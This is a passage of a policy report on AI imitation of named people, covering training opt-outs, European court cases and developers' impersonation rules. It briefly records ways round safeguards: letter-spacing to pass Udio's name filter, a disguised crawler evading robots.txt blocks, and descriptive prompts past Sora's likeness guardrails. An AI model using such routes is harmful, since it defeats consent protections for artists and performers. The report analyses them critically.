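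Limits on use could follow the division between Zhou's two files. The company would keep the file on Feld's work, delete the one on her manner, and take her name off the agent. This would also reduce a problem. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) notes that people may treat an agent's answers as the views of the person it copies, although she cannot correct them. If the Shandong agent gives someone bad advice about sick leave, people may blame the specialist it copies. A promise not to replace anyone would be harder to enforce, because an employer can usually find another reason for a redundancy.

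An end date would require the company to retire the agent after the employee leaves, perhaps following a six-month handover. Text files are easy to delete, but if a company trains a model on chat logs before deleting them, the model keeps what it learned. The rule would therefore have to cover training too, for example by requiring a separate adapter for each person that can be deleted. Employers could fairly object to deleting a check they added after an expensive outage, so an end date makes more sense for the agent's name and personality than for every lesson in the work file.

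Employees might also share more if employers let them withdraw their contributions. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, participants rated how various conditions would affect their willingness to share, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. They gave the power to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution an average rating of 6.03 for AI reuse and 5.26 for human reuse. Credit received average ratings of 6.07 and 4.97, though some participants preferred to stay anonymous.

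Wang supports "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that AI gets from their skills. The payments may be disappointingly small, even for an agent based on one person. If the HR agent answers 300 questions a month and saves four minutes on each, it saves 20 hours of work, worth $600 at $30 an hour. A 10% share would pay the former employee $60 a month. Someone whose conversations were a small part of a pooled assistant's data would get far less.

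Collective bargaining is better suited to pooled systems, where one person's refusal achieves little. If Feld says no, the company can probably build much the same checklist from her colleagues' reviews. Her chats also contain her colleagues' messages, and she cannot consent for them. A union could negotiate notice, limits and payment for everyone before the company collects anything, as SAG-AFTRA did for replicas of actors. Qian and Yu want governments to set the framework and let companies, unions and workers negotiate how skills are used and how the benefits are divided. Employees with no union have less bargaining power. Meta employees petitioned the company to scrap its programme, but management offered a 30-minute pause and suspended the recording only after the data leak.

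## Can people keep their work and voice out of training data?

People can tell AI companies not to train on their work, and some of the largest companies' crawlers appear to comply. But an opt-out usually covers one website or one file, and a model can still imitate someone by using copies from elsewhere or samples a user supplies. In the European Union, an opt-out has legal force, though courts disagree about the form it must take.

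### Four ways to opt out

Jana Brandt, a hypothetical illustrator in Leipzig, shows her picture-book drawings on her own website. Her simplest option is robots.txt, a text file with rules for crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk. She can use the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site.

Brandt has to name each company's crawler separately. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed websites in five European countries and found that 20% to 42% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, listed only one company's crawlers. The file also cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. According to ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt*, an American court has ruled that the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. To enforce the ban, Brandt would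 need her server, or a network company such as Cloudflare, to refuse the crawlers' requests.

She can also put a "do not train" tag inside each image file, and the tag may stay with the picture when someone copies it. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* warns that a developer's software can read the tag only after downloading the file, and that some social media sites, including X and Pinterest, remove such tags.

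Spawning, a company that makes tools for artists, runs a Do Not Train Registry where Brandt can enter her web domain once to cover everything on it. This works only if developers check their training images against the registry. Stability AI promised in 2022 to honour it for one model, but no law specifically requires developers to check it. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of such projects, lists no update after September 2025.

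A contract can forbid training too. If Brandt's publisher promises not to license her pictures to AI developers and then licenses them anyway, she can sue the publisher for breach, but not the developer. A website's terms of use are weaker still, since a crawler can fetch a picture without anyone reading the terms.

### The search for a common standard

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten technical ways for publishers to refuse AI training, and these are not always consistent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on one vocabulary for stating such preferences. Under its drafts, a site could refuse training by sending the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n".

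The IETF group's work on a standard way to state AI usage preferences is unfinished. Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* in August. But the companion draft, which says where a crawler should look for these preferences, had expired, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* found no deployment that month. The group had earlier tried to finalise the documents but failed to reach consensus. According to IETF meeting notes, it is not building any means of enforcement.

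Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website publish licence terms and a price as well as a refusal. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) released version 1.0 in December 2025 and says more than 1,500 organisations endorse it, including the Associated Press and The Guardian. A publisher's endorsement does not oblige an AI company to pay. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a different system, argues that websites are using robots.txt, a way to state preferences, as a licensing system. RSL does provide a licence, but it still depends on developers reading and honouring the terms.

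### What European law adds

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For work published online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to do this. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. The European Commission can fine a provider that does not, but a rightsholder would have to sue for copyright infringement to get any money.

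The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. It also states that following the code does not by itself amount to compliance with copyright law, and that reservations of rights in other appropriate forms still have effect. The Commission consulted on which signals to recognise but had published no list by October 2026, according to Lawenda. Brandt therefore has more reason to trust robots.txt than a registry entry or a tag.

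A worker who uses robots.txt carelessly may still fail to keep her work out of training data. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found that excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The main dispute over plain-language opt-outs concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with their descriptions. In 2021 it downloaded Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website to check that the image matched its description. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reports that the agency's terms banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

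The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research. In side remarks, it suggested that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software can now understand them. The Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but held that the terms in this case were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

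Given the date, the answer could be different for a picture downloaded today. Lawenda used a language model to identify opt-outs in websites' terms, and an AI company would struggle to convince a judge that its product cannot understand "do not train AI on these pictures". A Danish court accepted in October 2025 that a ban on a public web page could be enough, although Open Future's *LAION Round 2* notes that the case did not concern AI training.

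Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy but said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December. A referral would delay the answer.

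The research exception may matter more to Brandt than the wording of her opt-out, because it does not let her opt out at all. The first Hamburg court applied the exception even though companies might use the dataset commercially (judgment published in Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). A company that later follows LAION's links makes its own copies and has to check for opt-outs itself. Because this may happen months or years after LAION collected the links, Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues that companies should check again at the time of training.

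Other courts may limit the mining exception. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the exception allows copying to build a dataset but not copying in the training of the model itself, according to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025). On that view, developers may need permission even from people who never opted out. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reported that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice took a position more favourable to developers in November 2026, when he considered in a case about Google's Gemini that training mostly remains lawful.

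### Britain drops its preferred plan

The UK government originally wanted a similar rule, under which developers could train on copyright works unless the rightsholder objected. Only 3% of respondents to its consultation supported this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. When the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it "no longer has a preferred option". The government plans to gather more evidence before changing the law.

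British law has a mining exception only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission. It can avoid this requirement by training elsewhere. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), Getty Images' case against Stability AI partly failed because the training took place outside Britain. By contrast, a Munich court ruled in July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright by training on GEMA's songs in the United States.

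### How many sites opt out

Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. In October 2026 Lawenda examined 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains and found opt-outs on 1.3% of them. The rate ranged from 0.70% for German sites to 3.82% for Czech ones.

Popular sites are more likely to block GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 25.2% of the top thousand sites fully blocked it in August and September 2025, compared with 10.6% of the top million.

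Lawenda's opt-out rates are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a free web archive that excludes sites blocking its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list.

Many opt-outs come from a platform's default settings rather than a site owner's decision. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, adds a line refusing AI training unless the shop changes the setting, and about 60% of its Czech shops carry that line. Squarespace offers a similar setting but leaves it off by default, and only 0.19% of its live sites use it. Without the largest source of opt-outs, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. German courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as a reservation by the rightsholder, although the Hamburg appeal court was willing to treat the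 stock agency's terms as Kneschke's own.

### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested crawlers on a busy university website in early 2025. They made its robots.txt file stricter every two weeks, ending with a version that banned most bots from every page. They measured what share of each bot's requests went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

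GPTBot, Amazonbot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot all scored 100%. PerplexityBot scored 20% and ByteDance's Bytespider 3%, though neither company had promised to obey. Headless browsers, which scrapers often use without identifying themselves, scored 1%. But only about 30% of GPTBot's requests followed the rules under an earlier version that closed all but one folder. On this evidence, Brandt would be wiser to close her whole site than just her gallery.

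The test covered one website, and Kim and colleagues identified bots by their self-reported names, which other scrapers can fake. A company can also send a crawler under a different name. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was doing this to reach sites that had blocked its declared crawler, as *terms.txt* recounts. Even a perfect score shows only that a crawler stayed off the site, and the company could have obtained the same pictures elsewhere.

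### Following Brandt's opt-out

Suppose that in January 2026 Brandt blocks every AI crawler she can find, tags her files and registers her domain. Her publisher's site still shows sample pages, bookshops show her covers, and parents have saved her foxes to Pinterest, which removes her tags. She doesn't control the robots.txt files on any of those sites. Because Article 4 refers to reserving works, she might argue that her reservation covers the copies too. But a developer that finds one of her foxes on a bookshop's page has no easy way to know that she has objected. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, respondents to the British consultation similarly said that individual creators could not realistically opt out across every platform and copy.

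Work can also enter training data through web archives such as Common Crawl. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, only 18% to 53% of sites that block named AI crawlers also block Common Crawl's. Common Crawl (2025) said it published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received in September 2025, partly because many users of its archive did not know about them.

Her opt-out also does not affect a model that was trained on her pictures in 2024. To remove their influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without them or attempt unlearning, and neither would change copies that people have already downloaded.

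Suppose a critic has praised Brandt's "scratchy foxes under enormous moons, in washed-out ochre". A model can learn from that review what people associate with her name, and a user can type the same description without naming her. Brandt cannot opt the review out of training because she does not own it, and she does not own the style it describes either.

A user can also photograph three spreads from one of Brandt's books and ask a model for a fourth. As with a voice clone, the model needs no earlier training on her work. Some newer signals have a separate setting for material that an AI system uses to answer a request, but a setting on Brandt's website cannot stop a user from photographing a copy of her book.

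Other people own the recordings of Hester Lind's narration and run the websites that sell them, so she has no robots.txt file to edit. She may have to rely on an author to opt out for her, as narrators at Findaway Voices did. Her best chance is to get a term barring AI training on her recordings into her contract before she records.

An opt-out is most useful for new work that appears mainly on a site its creator controls. It will probably do little to prevent imitation of an illustrator who has twenty years of pictures all over the web, though it could still support a copyright claim over later training in Europe.

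### Cloaking the pictures

Some artists alter their pictures before publishing them. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes that people barely notice but that cause a model trained on the pictures to learn the wrong style. Unlike a line in robots.txt, this protection stays with a picture when someone copies it to another site.

Later research found that Glaze's protection does not last reliably. Simple image processing can remove much of it, and researchers have built tools that detect and strip out such cloaks. Brandt cannot improve the cloak on a picture that a stranger has already saved, while removal methods keep getting better. Glaze may hinder someone who collects pictures carelessly, but she should not count on it against someone determined to copy her.

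### Should companies have to ask first?

Under an opt-in rule, developers could train only on work whose owners had agreed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) objects that developers have instead treated anything they can reach online as available. Lawenda's figures support the objection. Opt-outs cover between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites when the platform turns them on, but at most 2.1% when owners have to do it themselves. Owners' wishes probably don't differ that much between platforms, so a missing opt-out is poor evidence of consent. Opt-in would also spare Brandt from having to learn ten kinds of signal, and if she answered late, her work would not already be in a finished model.

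Developers can reply that asking every owner for permission would cost too much. If finding an owner and recording the answer cost one cent per picture, a dataset the size of LAION's would cost $58.5 million before anyone received a fee. At a dollar per picture, the total would be $5.85 billion, and many owners would still never be found. The richest companies could buy archives from large publishers, perhaps without asking the illustrators. Researchers and small developers could lose access to training data, and models might get worse at languages such as Slovak, which have less text to begin with.

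This reply is persuasive for a general model, which needs huge amounts of material and to which one illustrator's pictures contribute little. It is hardly persuasive when a developer fine-tunes a model on Brandt's books to sell pictures like hers, because the developer has only one person to ask and already knows who she is.

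## How should a model respond when asked to imitate a named person?

A model can reasonably write a page in a living novelist's style without asking her, but it should not clone a narrator's voice without the narrator's consent. Developers' published rules roughly match this distinction, but most of them are about deception and offer little guidance on openly labelled imitations that compete with the person's own work.

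### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave, has a rule called "Respect creators and their rights", which neither users nor developers can override. In the rule's two examples, a model should decline to reproduce the lyrics of a song still under copyright and decline to help a user get past a news site's paywall. Both examples protect particular works, and the rule does not mention style. If a user wants a new song in the same songwriter's manner, the model's only guidance is the Spec's general preference for helping people.

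The 2025 Spec also protects private information about real people, so a model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. In one example that comes close to impersonation, a user asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse, then offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work and following social and professional norms. A user who asks for a book in a novelist's style affects her, though she is not part of the conversation. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent, which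 here is the user's wish for the book, the foundation of the whole approach.

The reorganisation probably changes little for imitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions of the Spec similar in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The lyrics and paywall examples have the same problem. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec anyway (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

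OpenAI sets separate rules for its customers in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. These forbid impersonation, and they also forbid using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A publisher that cloned Hester Lind's voice and printed "AI voice" on every cover could argue that it had confused nobody, although she had lost her bookings to the clone. The publisher might still break publicity law, which OpenAI says its policies do not replace.

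Anthropic leaves more to its models' judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how its Claude models should think and behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, while accepting that analysis, brief quotation and parody are usually legitimate. The constitution's honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it plays a role the user has set up. Anthropic's usage policy separately bars deceptive impersonation. Claude therefore has no general reason to refuse a pastiche, but it has to decide for itself how much weight to give a novelist's income.

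Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also focuses on deception. It forbids deceiving people by impersonating anyone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure, though Google may make exceptions for educational or artistic reasons.

### Artists' names and blocked voices

Image services often have stricter rules on style than chatbots do. After OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios, The Decoder reported. Users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. This distinction seems hard to justify, because it protects an illustrator who works alone but not Hayao Miyazaki, the Ghibli co-founder whose drawing defined the studio's look. A user could also get around the block by describing Jana Brandt's foxes without naming her.

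Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) is broader. It prohibits people who submit AI-generated pictures to Adobe's stock library from using an artist's name, a real person's name or a phrase such as "in the style of" in their prompts, titles or keywords. This makes good sense for a marketplace, because without the rule on keywords, a customer who searched for Brandt's name might find many imitations before a picture she drew.

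Filters that block the use of real people's names and likenesses can also block legitimate work. In *FEEDBACK*, a post on Google's developer forum, an artist complained that a video tool had refused to animate a figure on the grounds that it couldn't use real people's names or likenesses. The artist claimed to own the rights to the figure and had not typed a name.

Music and voice companies have used similar blocks. Record companies that sued the music generator Udio in 2024 said they got around its filter by putting spaces between the letters of Mariah Carey's name. The speech company ElevenLabs keeps a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone, starting with candidates in major elections. A list of voices is harder to evade than a list of names because the software compares sounds, but such a list protects only the people on it.

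There is good reason to treat voices and faces more strictly than prose. A few seconds of a familiar voice can persuade listeners that a particular person is speaking, while a few sentences in a novelist's style rarely persuade anyone that she wrote them unless her name is attached. It is less clear why pictures in an illustrator's style should have stricter rules than stories in a novelist's, since the public usually can't identify either person from the style alone.

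### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 to invited users in the autumn of 2025, living people were supposed to opt in before anyone could generate their voice or likeness. Within weeks, users had made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed and received no payment. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA and said he was worried for "all performers whose work and identity can be misused in this way", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

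On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the union, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. In the statement, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and said it had strengthened its guardrails. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI did not explain what it had changed.

The statement also did not explain how Cranston's likeness had got past the original guardrails. Users may have described him without naming him. If someone asks for a chemistry teacher who makes drugs in the New Mexico desert, a video model may well generate the face of the actor who played that part on television. A filter that checks only the prompt would find no name to block. To enforce its rule, OpenAI would also have had to check who appeared in the finished video.

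The opt-in rule did not cover the dead. Users made clips of Robin Williams, Tupac Shakur, Stephen Hawking and others. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after what it called "disrespectful depictions", CBS News reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. It maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures, according to Biometric Update. King's daughter Bernice asked people to "please stop".

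Families and performers were never likely to succeed in policing such clips themselves. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, MPR News (2025) reported. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI later let users upload pictures of other people if they declared that those people had consented, while anyone who had made a reusable "character" of themselves could decide who used it and withdraw access. The character system gives the person real control, but the upload rule depends on the uploader's honesty.

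OpenAI decided to close the Sora app in April 2026 and end developers' access in September to free resources for more profitable work, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

### Why consent should matter

People can object to an imitation even when it fools nobody and takes no work from them. *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, in IBTimes UK, quotes Zelda Williams writing of the clips of her father, Robin Williams, that "it's NOT what he'd want". Viewers presumably knew that he had died in 2014, and he had no future work to lose. She objected to strangers making him perform. A living person has at least as strong an interest in deciding what she appears to say and do.

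The case for allowing portrayals without consent is good when the audience can see that someone else is doing the portraying. Nobody has ever had complete control over how others portray them. Impressionists mimic politicians, and film-makers invent dialogue for living people. If everyone could veto their own portrayal, the veto would be most useful to those with something to hide. The case is weaker for a realistic replica, because it appears to be the person.

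Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help deceive an audience. Opponents of a consent rule can answer that a labeled imitation doesn't deceive anyone and so should be allowed. A label may be enough for a recording that a teacher plays once to a class. Online, however, people can crop out a watermark or repost a clip without its caption, so whoever applied the label cannot promise that later viewers will see it. A label also wouldn't help Lind if she did not want a copy of her voice reading a politician's memoir.

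Developers' rules mostly leave out the argument that a model's imitation competes with the person it imitates. A clone can take a job that Lind would have done, and a model fine-tuned on a novelist's books can produce a manuscript's worth of text for a small fraction of a human writer's fee. The best reply is that human imitators also compete with the people they imitate, and that nobody has yet traced a particular author's lost sales to a model that copied her. But a clone, unlike a soundalike narrator, isn't limited by the hours one person can work. The argument is strongest when the customer wants Lind in particular and would not accept an invented voice.

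### Why it should not always be necessary

Styles belong to everyone, and most artists have benefited from that. If a model needed permission to imitate every style, it would have to decide where one writer's style ends and a genre begins, which judges have generally avoided doing.

Supporters of consent can reply that this freedom to imitate developed when imitation took years of practice. A writer who spends that long learning from a novelist usually picks up other influences and some habits of her own, so her work rarely substitutes for the novelist's. A model can imitate the novelist without those years of practice. This is a fair reason for caution about close, book-length imitations of one person, but it does not justify refusing to write a paragraph.

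OpenAI does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A general ban on unlicensed style imitation would come close to this, because a few companies would in effect create a right that copyright law does not provide and apply it to more than a billion users. Requiring consent for voice clones is less of a problem, since several legislatures and courts already require it for many uses.

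Imitation is also how people learn. Art students copy paintings, and young writers try out other people's sentences. The usual view is that students learn by doing the copying themselves and get little from watching a model do it. That is a reason for the model to comment on a student's attempt at a novelist's style instead of writing it for her, and it applies whether or not the novelist agreed to be imitated.

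Parody and criticism need more protection, because the target is often the person least likely to give permission. Supporters of consent can say that a parody has to be recognisable but not indistinguishable from the real thing. A cartoon voice and an absurd script are usually enough. Some satire does depend on the audience briefly believing it, and a model that avoids realistic replicas will sometimes hinder it. That seems acceptable for audio and video, because a clip can easily lose its context. Written parody does not need a similar restriction.

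One objection to refusals is that they mainly protect famous people. A name filter can catch only the names it has been given, and Cranston had a union and talent agencies to take up his case. Joanne Jang, then in charge of model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection from its image generator. It instead created an opt-out list for public figures. The list helps only people who know about it and expect to be imitated, which probably excludes most audiobook narrators.

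It is better to check consent whenever anyone uploads a recording to be cloned. The software then only has to establish that the speaker has agreed, whether that is Bryan Cranston or Hester Lind. There is no equivalent check for prose, which is another reason not to make permission a general requirement for writing in someone's style.

### What should change the answer

A model should first establish what the user wants to copy. Imitating a recognisable voice or face needs more care than imitating a prose style. So does attaching a person's name to advice, because readers may take it as an endorsement. It also matters whether the person is alive, because a living person can be asked for permission and can lose work. After a death, the concern about lost work mostly disappears, but a grieving family may still have good reason to object to a replica, and some laws give heirs a say.

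Purpose and disclosure can make an otherwise harmful imitation acceptable. A hundred words in a columnist's style might be useful in a lesson but a fraud if someone posts them under her name. A disclosure should be hard to separate from the output. For audio, that might mean a spoken notice at the start as well as a line in the description.

One way to judge whether an imitation substitutes for paid work is to ask what the user would have bought without it. Someone who wants Lind's voice on a commercial audiobook would probably have had to hire Lind, but a parent who wants a bedtime story in a famous author's style would probably not have commissioned the author.

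How much evidence of consent a model should want depends on the harm if the user is lying. Suppose *p* is the probability that the person agreed, *B* is the benefit of helping a user who has permission, and *H* is the harm of helping one who does not. Helping does more good than harm on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, as it might be for a short pastiche, the model should help even if the chance of permission is only about 9%. For a convincing voice clone, the harm might be nine times the benefit, so the chance of permission has to exceed 90%. A typed assurance that "she said yes" will not usually raise the chance that high, because a dishonest user can type it too.

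OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models never to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intentions. That is sensible, since people with bad intentions can learn the right answer. Permission is different because it depends on someone else and can leave a record. A chatbot can't do much to verify that record, but the service it runs in can, for example by requiring the person being imitated to read a random sentence aloud. The model should send the user to that check and not accept a substitute.

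The following seven recommendations are this report's own reasoning, and no developer has adopted them as a set.

### A class exercise and a novel for sale

If a teacher asks for a few lines about missing a bus in the style of the living novelist who wrote about Marrick and the late ferry, the model should write them. It might offer "The bus had gone. Owen had missed four that week, and blamed his shoes for three", then point out which of her habits it borrowed. The sentences are new, the class knows they are an imitation, and nobody will read them instead of buying the novel, so asking the novelist's permission would waste her time and the teacher's. If a student wanted to hand in the model's version as their own work, that would be academic dishonesty, which OpenAI's usage policies forbid.

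A user wants a 90,000-word thriller in the same novelist's style, to sell under the user's own name. This is the hardest of the seven cases to judge. The model should help with the book and use the qualities the user admires, such as dry humour, short sentences and remote islands. It should invent its own characters and plot and bring in other influences, and should not try to make the whole book pass for hers. It should also leave her name out of the title, sales description and keywords. It can explain this in one sentence, without lecturing the user on artists' livelihoods.

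Most users would lose little if the model didn't closely imitate a named novelist, because they want a good thriller. The exception is a user whose business plan depends on readers finding the book almost the same as the novelist's, and she has the most to lose from such a book. If the novelist has hired the user to continue her series, the model can follow her style as closely as the contract allows.

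The recommendation is stricter than copyright law, which would let a human ghostwriter take the job. A developer that gave more weight to users' freedom could reasonably let its model comply in full, especially while there is so little evidence of lost sales. The rule would also be difficult to apply consistently, because users tend to write books one scene at a time, and a model that sees only one scene may be unable to tell that it belongs to a novel for sale. The model should judge by what it has seen and not question everyone who asks for a page of pastiche.

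### A narrator's voice and the user's own

A small publisher uploads three minutes of Lind's narration and asks a model to read a new novel in her voice. The model should decline until the service has confirmed that she agreed to this book. Her voice identifies her, the recording would replace work she is paid for, and labeling it as AI-generated would not restore her choice or her fee. The model can offer an invented voice that is low and unhurried, as long as it does not adjust that voice until it sounds like Lind. She may still lose the booking to this alternative, but it does not use her identity to replace her.

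An agent that can operate other software should not get around the refusal by sending the recording to a cloning service that has no checks. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 Model Spec has a new instruction against evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would fit this case.

If Lind has agreed, the model should imitate her only for the titles she approved, and the service should be able to give the model a list of them.

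A model should normally agree to clone a user's own voice once the user has passed a live reading test. Suppose a retired teacher has a disease that will take away his speech, and he wants a clone so that he can still talk to his family. Refusing him would protect nobody, because the voice is his own.

The usual test, reading a random sentence aloud, could exclude the people who need a clone most. If the teacher has already lost his speech, he cannot take the test, and an old recording by itself does not prove that he is the speaker. The service should offer another way to verify him, such as an identity check together with a letter from a speech therapist. It should not just take the user's word, since anyone with a recording of Lind could then claim to be her.

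### A politician's monologue and a doctor's signature

If a user asks for a comic monologue in which a sitting senator blames potholes on disloyal roads, the model should write it. Nobody should need a politician's permission to make fun of him. The script can borrow the senator's catchphrases and mannerisms, because the joke depends on the audience recognising him.

If the user then wants the senator's voice, the model should offer an obvious caricature with a spoken notice that it is a parody. It should decline to make a clip that could pass for a real speech, especially close to an election. This precaution goes beyond the law, since the legal exceptions for parody may protect some realistic clips. OpenAI's usage policies also bar customers from using its models for political campaigning, so a comedian's sketch should be fine, but the same sketch may not be if the senator's opponent commissioned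 it.

Suppose the owner of a website that sells supplements wants an article on blood pressure "by" a named cardiologist who has never seen it. The model should refuse to attach her name. Readers would trust the article because of her training when deciding what to take, and a mistake could injure them and damage her reputation. A small notice that AI wrote the article would not fix this, because her name would be there only to make the advice more believable. Grammarly's Expert Review put real people's names on generic editing tips, and this article would put hers on generic medical advice.

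The model can still write an unsigned article that cites good medical sources, or summarise what the cardiologist has published and link to it. If the user is the cardiologist or her assistant, the model can prepare a draft for her to correct and sign, so that the advice would be hers by the time anyone read it.

### An agent that answers as a former colleague

Nora Feld's former manager uploads six years of her code reviews and chats, then asks for an agent called Nora that answers as she would. The model should offer to turn the reviews into a checklist for the team, leaving out her name, private messages and way of talking. The company can reasonably claim the lessons about its own code, and it can apply them without copying Feld's personality.

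Feld's consent would change the answer. She might be happy to leave a "Nora" behind for a while, perhaps for a fee. An employer can easily ask her before she leaves and keep a signed record, so the model has little reason to accept a vague assurance that she wouldn't mind. Where data protection law restricts the use of her messages, the company would also need a legal basis for the checklist, and the model should mention that before processing six years of chats.

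If the manager objects that a chatbot has no business limiting what a company does with its own files, one answer is that OpenAI restricts similar copying of its own models. Its usage policies forbid customers to train a substitute for those models on the models' outputs, or even on the corrections and rankings that customers provide. Feld's reviews consist largely of corrections, and she had no comparable terms to protect her when she wrote them.

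## How can models be trained to respond that way?

Training can teach a model which imitation requests need permission, but not whether a particular narrator has given it, so the service that runs the model has to check. The developer's first step is to choose the training data.

### Leaving work out of the training data

A developer can delete a person's work from the training data or give it less weight. If the developer multiplies the training error on Jana Brandt's pictures by 0.1, those pictures affect the model's parameters about a tenth as much. Multiplying by zero has the same effect as deleting the pictures.

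Deleting a person's recordings from the training data hardly reduces a speech model's ability to imitate their voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on recordings of about 7,000 people, then trained it again from scratch without ten of them. Software scored how closely the model's imitations matched those ten voices, on a scale where two real recordings of the same person averaged 0.66 and recordings of two different people averaged 0.09. The imitations scored 0.708 when the ten speakers were in the training data and 0.687 when they were not. The model had learned how voices vary in general, so it could also copy voices it had not been trained on.

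Deleting a novelist's books from the training data does little to prevent imitation when a user pastes in three of her chapters, though it should help more when the user types only her name.

Developers can also keep an author's style separate from the general model. *FAVoR* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 bloggers who trained a writing model together without sharing their posts. The usual way of combining their contributions kept the text fluent but made their styles harder to tell apart. *FAVoR* proposes keeping each writer's style in a private adapter on the writer's own device. A novelist could then hold the only file that makes the model write like her, though the shared part of the model may still contain traces of her work.

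### Turning one request into training data

After general training, the developer teaches the model how to respond to requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's written rules include short examples, most of them hard cases near the boundary. The examples usually pair an answer that follows a rule with one that breaks it.

Suppose a developer turns the earlier recommendation about a novel for sale into a written rule that the model should add other influences, keep the author's name out of the marketing, and explain this briefly. The developer then tests the rule with a prompt from a user who has finished eleven chapters of an island thriller. The user wants a twelfth chapter that fans of the novelist who wrote about Marrick couldn't tell from her work, and a sales description that mentions her.

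The model writes several candidate answers, and a grader, often another model with the rule in front of it, scores each out of 10:

| Candidate answer | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
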